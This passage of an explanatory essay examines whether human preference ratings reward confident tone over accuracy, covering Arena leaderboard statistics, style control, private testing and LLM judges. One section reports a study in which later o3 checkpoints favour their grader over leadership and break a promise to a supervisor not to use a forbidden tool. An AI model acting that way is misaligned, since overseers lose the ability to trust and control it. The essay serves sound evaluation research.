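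Hosking's criticism is that a pleasing response may not be useful. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, some scores don't reliably measure even how pleasing a response is. But most of the repeated ratings in PRISM were fairly close, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their argument is also weaker against error annotation, because a question such as whether a recipe gives the right oven temperature has a correct answer even if the annotator has no opinion.

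Their main test, asking the same person again, would also fail to detect the bias that Hosking found, because an annotator who always trusts a confident tone will give the same wrong answer each time.

### Unknown confounders and direct measures

Researchers can plant the same false statement in a cautious response and an assertive one to measure how much tone affects annotators, as Park and colleagues did. But they have to suspect tone first, and Hosking expects there to be other confounders besides assertiveness. He calls it "an impossible task to try to find them all". Researchers can also use planted errors to measure how many mistakes annotators miss overall, whatever the cause, but that figure will not carry over to a new model whose responses are persuasive in a way that the test responses were not.

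This is the best argument for Hosking's second remedy, measuring more directly whether a response is useful. Beck's experiment shows what such a measure could look like, although it was not designed as one. The researchers counted how often people ended up with the correct emissions figure, rather than asking whether they liked the AI suggestions. In a test like this, a persuasive but wrong suggestion counts against the system even if nobody knows in advance what makes it persuasive.

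The result would still depend on the users, since people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. A developer would have to decide whose success to count. The method also needs a task with a result that someone can check. An emissions figure is easy to check, and a how-to guide can be checked if researchers are willing to watch people follow it. Success is less clear for a product description, because the seller wants a sale and the buyer wants to know what the product is like.

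## What the argument means for training, leaderboards and model judges

If people give confident responses higher ratings, a model trained to earn high ratings should learn to sound confident, even if it gets no more accurate. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this in the responses from their second study, which used preambles to vary the tone.

### Llama 2 and Command

The overall rating had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Different people rated tone and quality, so the link can't come from an annotator's good impression on one question affecting their answer to the next. But Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether readers reward confidence or whether good responses come across as confident because they are good.

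The preamble results don't settle this, although responses written under the cautious preamble got the lowest ratings. When Cohere's Command 52B was given that preamble and asked how to make sloe gin, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Most readers would rate that answer lower whatever they thought of its tone.

When the researchers compared models, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same overall rating. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, and Hosking suspects that this raised its assertiveness more than its quality. He would prefer a model like Command, which scored well while sounding less assertive.

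Hosking and his co-authors call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models came from different companies, differed in size by a factor of four and were trained on different data, and any of these differences could affect tone. It is also unclear how their training methods differed. Hosking's article describes Command as trained without RLHF, and a table of examples in the paper labels it "No RLHF", but the paper also says that Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. It describes Llama 2's training as on-policy, meaning that the model was trained on scores for responses it was producing at the time, and Command's as off-policy, meaning that the responses came from elsewhere. Both models were therefore trained on human preferences, and the comparison is at best between two ways of using them.

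Cohere also had an interest in the result, since all three authors had ties to the company and by 2024 Bartolo was leading the team that built Command. That interest doesn't make the ratings wrong, since crowdworkers supplied them, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the comparison. A better experiment would train copies of one base model with and without human preferences, and test whether assertiveness rises faster than quality. Hosking and colleagues leave this to future work.

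### Training towards approval

Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimizing a model for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Hosking's worry is similar, but it concerns a confident tone rather than agreement with the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, followed a single model through its training, which the Llama 2 comparison could not do. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. To test whether each version followed the preferences of its automated grader or of OpenAI's leadership, they fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's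 documents, the grader rewards code with single quotation marks and leadership wants double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The more often the first copy used single quotation marks compared with the second, the more that version of o3 favored the grader's preference over leadership's.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the model's choices changed little over training. In a higher-stakes conflict, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the opposite. An early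 version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

This supports Hosking only by analogy, because the graders were programs scoring code and nobody measured assertiveness. His concern also doesn't require a model to have any representation of who scores it, since a model can become more assertive simply because assertive responses scored well. More accurate ratings would fix that, but they might not fix what Højmark and colleagues found. A model that does whatever its grader rewards will also score well with an accurate grader, and developers have no easy way during training to tell it from a model that does what they intended.

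### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, is based on preference scores, though Hosking does not discuss leaderboards. Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

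Arena ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. Each language model gets a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to points. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked without being compared directly. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

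Hosking's findings suggest that leaderboard votes will partly reward surface qualities, because nobody pays the voters, trains them or asks them to look anything up. But voters ask their own questions, so someone who wants help with their own code may notice a mistake that a crowdworker reading a stranger's how-to guide would miss.

The operators tested for style effects themselves in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four features to the formula: the differences between the two responses in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression then estimated how much each feature helped a response win and removed that effect from the models' strengths, which changed the ranking noticeably. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three formatting features. If the features are scaled by their standard deviation, as is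 common, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both smaller versions of a company's main model, were among those that fell furthest. That would be expected if small models can learn to write long, neatly formatted answers more easily than they can learn to be right. But the regression can't show that voters were mistaken. LMSYS points out that a response that works through a problem step by step will be longer and may also be better, in which case style control removes credit the model deserved. And because none of the four features measures accuracy, style control doesn't remove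 the credit voters gave to a short false answer.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the analysis to tone, using another language model to classify it. Very enthusiastic responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of tone, because the models that write enthusiastically may also be stronger or write longer responses. When the regression controlled for the model, length and formatting, the coefficients were only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. So there is good evidence that longer responses tend to win Arena votes, and less evidence that votes depend on tone. Neither analysis measured assertiveness, the confounder Hosking identified, which is different from enthusiasm.

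Arena has since adopted style control. In August 2025 the company announced that its new search leaderboard would go back to ranking without it while it studied style there, which implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for length, formatting and how long a response takes to load.

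### Llama 4 and private testing

In the same month as the tone analysis, Meta gave an example of what companies can do with such a target. It had entered a different version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard from the one it released. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and tightened its policies. The customized model was among those that dropped when Chen, Chiang and their co-authors controlled for style and tone. According to Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a stake in the argument, the model responded to the question "what time is it?" with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but never answered it.

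Meta evidently saw a difference between the model that would do best with voters and the one it wanted to give to developers. Hosking's argument predicts that difference, though a company might have other reasons for it, such as cost.

About three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) widened the dispute with *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined data from about two million Arena contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many variants and publish a score only for the one they released. Companies also got very different amounts of data from the site. Google's and OpenAI's models had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they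 disclose this. Hosking did not work on the paper, and its criticism is about access and selection, so it would stand even if he were wrong about annotators.

Picking the best of many variants raises a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is just noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the highest score. Margins of about ±21 points, as in this test, imply a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would on average score two standard errors too high, or about 21 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%.

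LMArena put the gain lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in after release. More votes shrink the error, so the two estimates are fairly close, and both are much smaller than the 100 points that critics took from a simulation in the paper. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

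The other way is to find out what voters like. If 27 variants write in different styles, testing shows which style wins, and this advantage will last because later voters will have much the same tastes. LMArena considers this a good thing, since a benchmark ought to help companies find their best model. Willison thought its reply missed the point, which was that private testing gives companies a reason to game the ranking. Who is right depends on Hosking's question of whether the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful.

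### The case for votes

Arena's operators argue that people bringing real tasks to the site produce evidence of usefulness that no fixed benchmark can match. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) provides some support for this. It modelled Arena votes the way economists model demand for competing products. The quality voters perceived in a model was strongly associated with its benchmark results and reasoning ability. Voters' tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, formatting and length.

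This makes it harder to treat every style effect as a bias. If one user wants a short answer and another wants a long one, both can vote sensibly for different responses. A single ranking is less useful in that case because it averages their votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with prompts, where one aggregate score often hides how models behave on different types. But hardly anyone wants a false answer, so differences in taste don't justify voting for one. Surge AI says it checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, and it gives examples in which the response with an invented fact won. The 52% figure depends on Surge AI's own judgements, and it chose the examples itself.

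Arena's main ranking gives each model one number. HUMAINE, the framework Petrova and colleagues used to compare models on separate criteria, is closer to Hosking's preferred approach. It helps less with accuracy, because participants judge trustworthiness from a conversation and the format doesn't prevent a confident tone from influencing them.

Arena has kept finding new confounders, as Hosking would expect. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some one-model chats into contests partway through in 2026. Voters in these contests favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases, but it could only do so after someone had noticed them.

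In June 2026 Arena also launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks. It relies less on asking people what they prefer, and uses signs such as whether users download the files a model makes, complain, or try again. This is closer to the direct measurement of usefulness that Hosking calls for, but two of the scores had flaws. One counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Another measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands, and gave no credit to a model whose commands never failed. Arena revised both in the autumn. Even a good measure of this kind can mislead, because a user may download a spreadsheet that is convincing but wrong.

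### LLM judges

Hosking doesn't discuss LLM judges directly, but at the end of his article he asks what happens when a model learns to predict human scores, and whether this amplifies the bias or introduces new biases. He was asking about reward models, though an LLM judge does much the same job. Arena says most language models are optimized with one or the other as a stand-in for human preference.

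A model judge could acquire human bias through its training. Developers usually build judges from models that have already learned from human preferences, and sometimes train them further on people's choices between responses. If those people favoured confident answers, the judge may have learned to favour them too. It might, however, do better than they did, because its training may have included the relevant fact and boredom doesn't affect it. Hosking's results are a reason to test judges for this bias, but they can't show that judges have it.

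The second route is validation, which can cause problems even if training has done no harm. Developers commonly check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one accurate response and one that is confident but wrong, and people pick the wrong one in 20 pairs. A judge that always chose the accurate response would agree with them on 80 pairs, while a judge that copied their mistakes would agree on all 100, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick the worse judge.

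ArenaHard uses an LLM judge to score models' answers to 500 fixed prompts. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's. That is impressive, but a correlation between rankings mostly reflects large differences between models, where the stronger model tends to win on both substance and style. It is weak evidence of whether the judge and the voters are both swayed by confident wording.

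Singh and colleagues also used ArenaHard to measure what a company gains from Arena's data. They fine-tuned a model on the same amount of data each time but raised the share that came from Arena from zero to 70%. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that no people had voted in this test, so it doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but anyone who relies on a model judge should still be concerned that the score more than doubled with limited benefit on other tasks. Some of that gain may be genuine, since the model had been trained on the kinds of requests that ArenaHard contains.

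Model judges, like voters, can favor longer answers. LMSYS took the idea for its style control partly from AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation whose developers had already added a correction for length.

Developers can give a judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria, instead of one broad question. Arena did something similar in October 2026, when it replaced simple rules for spotting failed commands with an LLM judge. The old rules had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. The new judge considers what each command was for, what happened, what caused any error, and whether the model fixed it. Arena reports that this is more accurate but gives no figures. This is a favourable case for an LLM judge, because the record contains all the evidence and tone matters little.

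Rubrics are likely to help less with factual accuracy in ordinary prose. A judge asked whether a response is true still has to know the answer or look it up, as Hosking's error annotators did. The criteria can also be poor, as the model-written ones in RubricBench were. Hosking and colleagues point to Wu and colleagues (2023), who trained a model with RLHF using detailed criteria applied to individual passages. Marking passages at least shows which claim a judge objected to, so somebody can check it.

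Planted errors can reveal whether assertiveness, Hosking's confounder, also skews a model judge's assessments. This test is easier to run on a model than on people, who would recognize the same false statement the second time. A model can assess the cautious and assertive versions of thousands of statements in separate sessions, with no memory of the first version.
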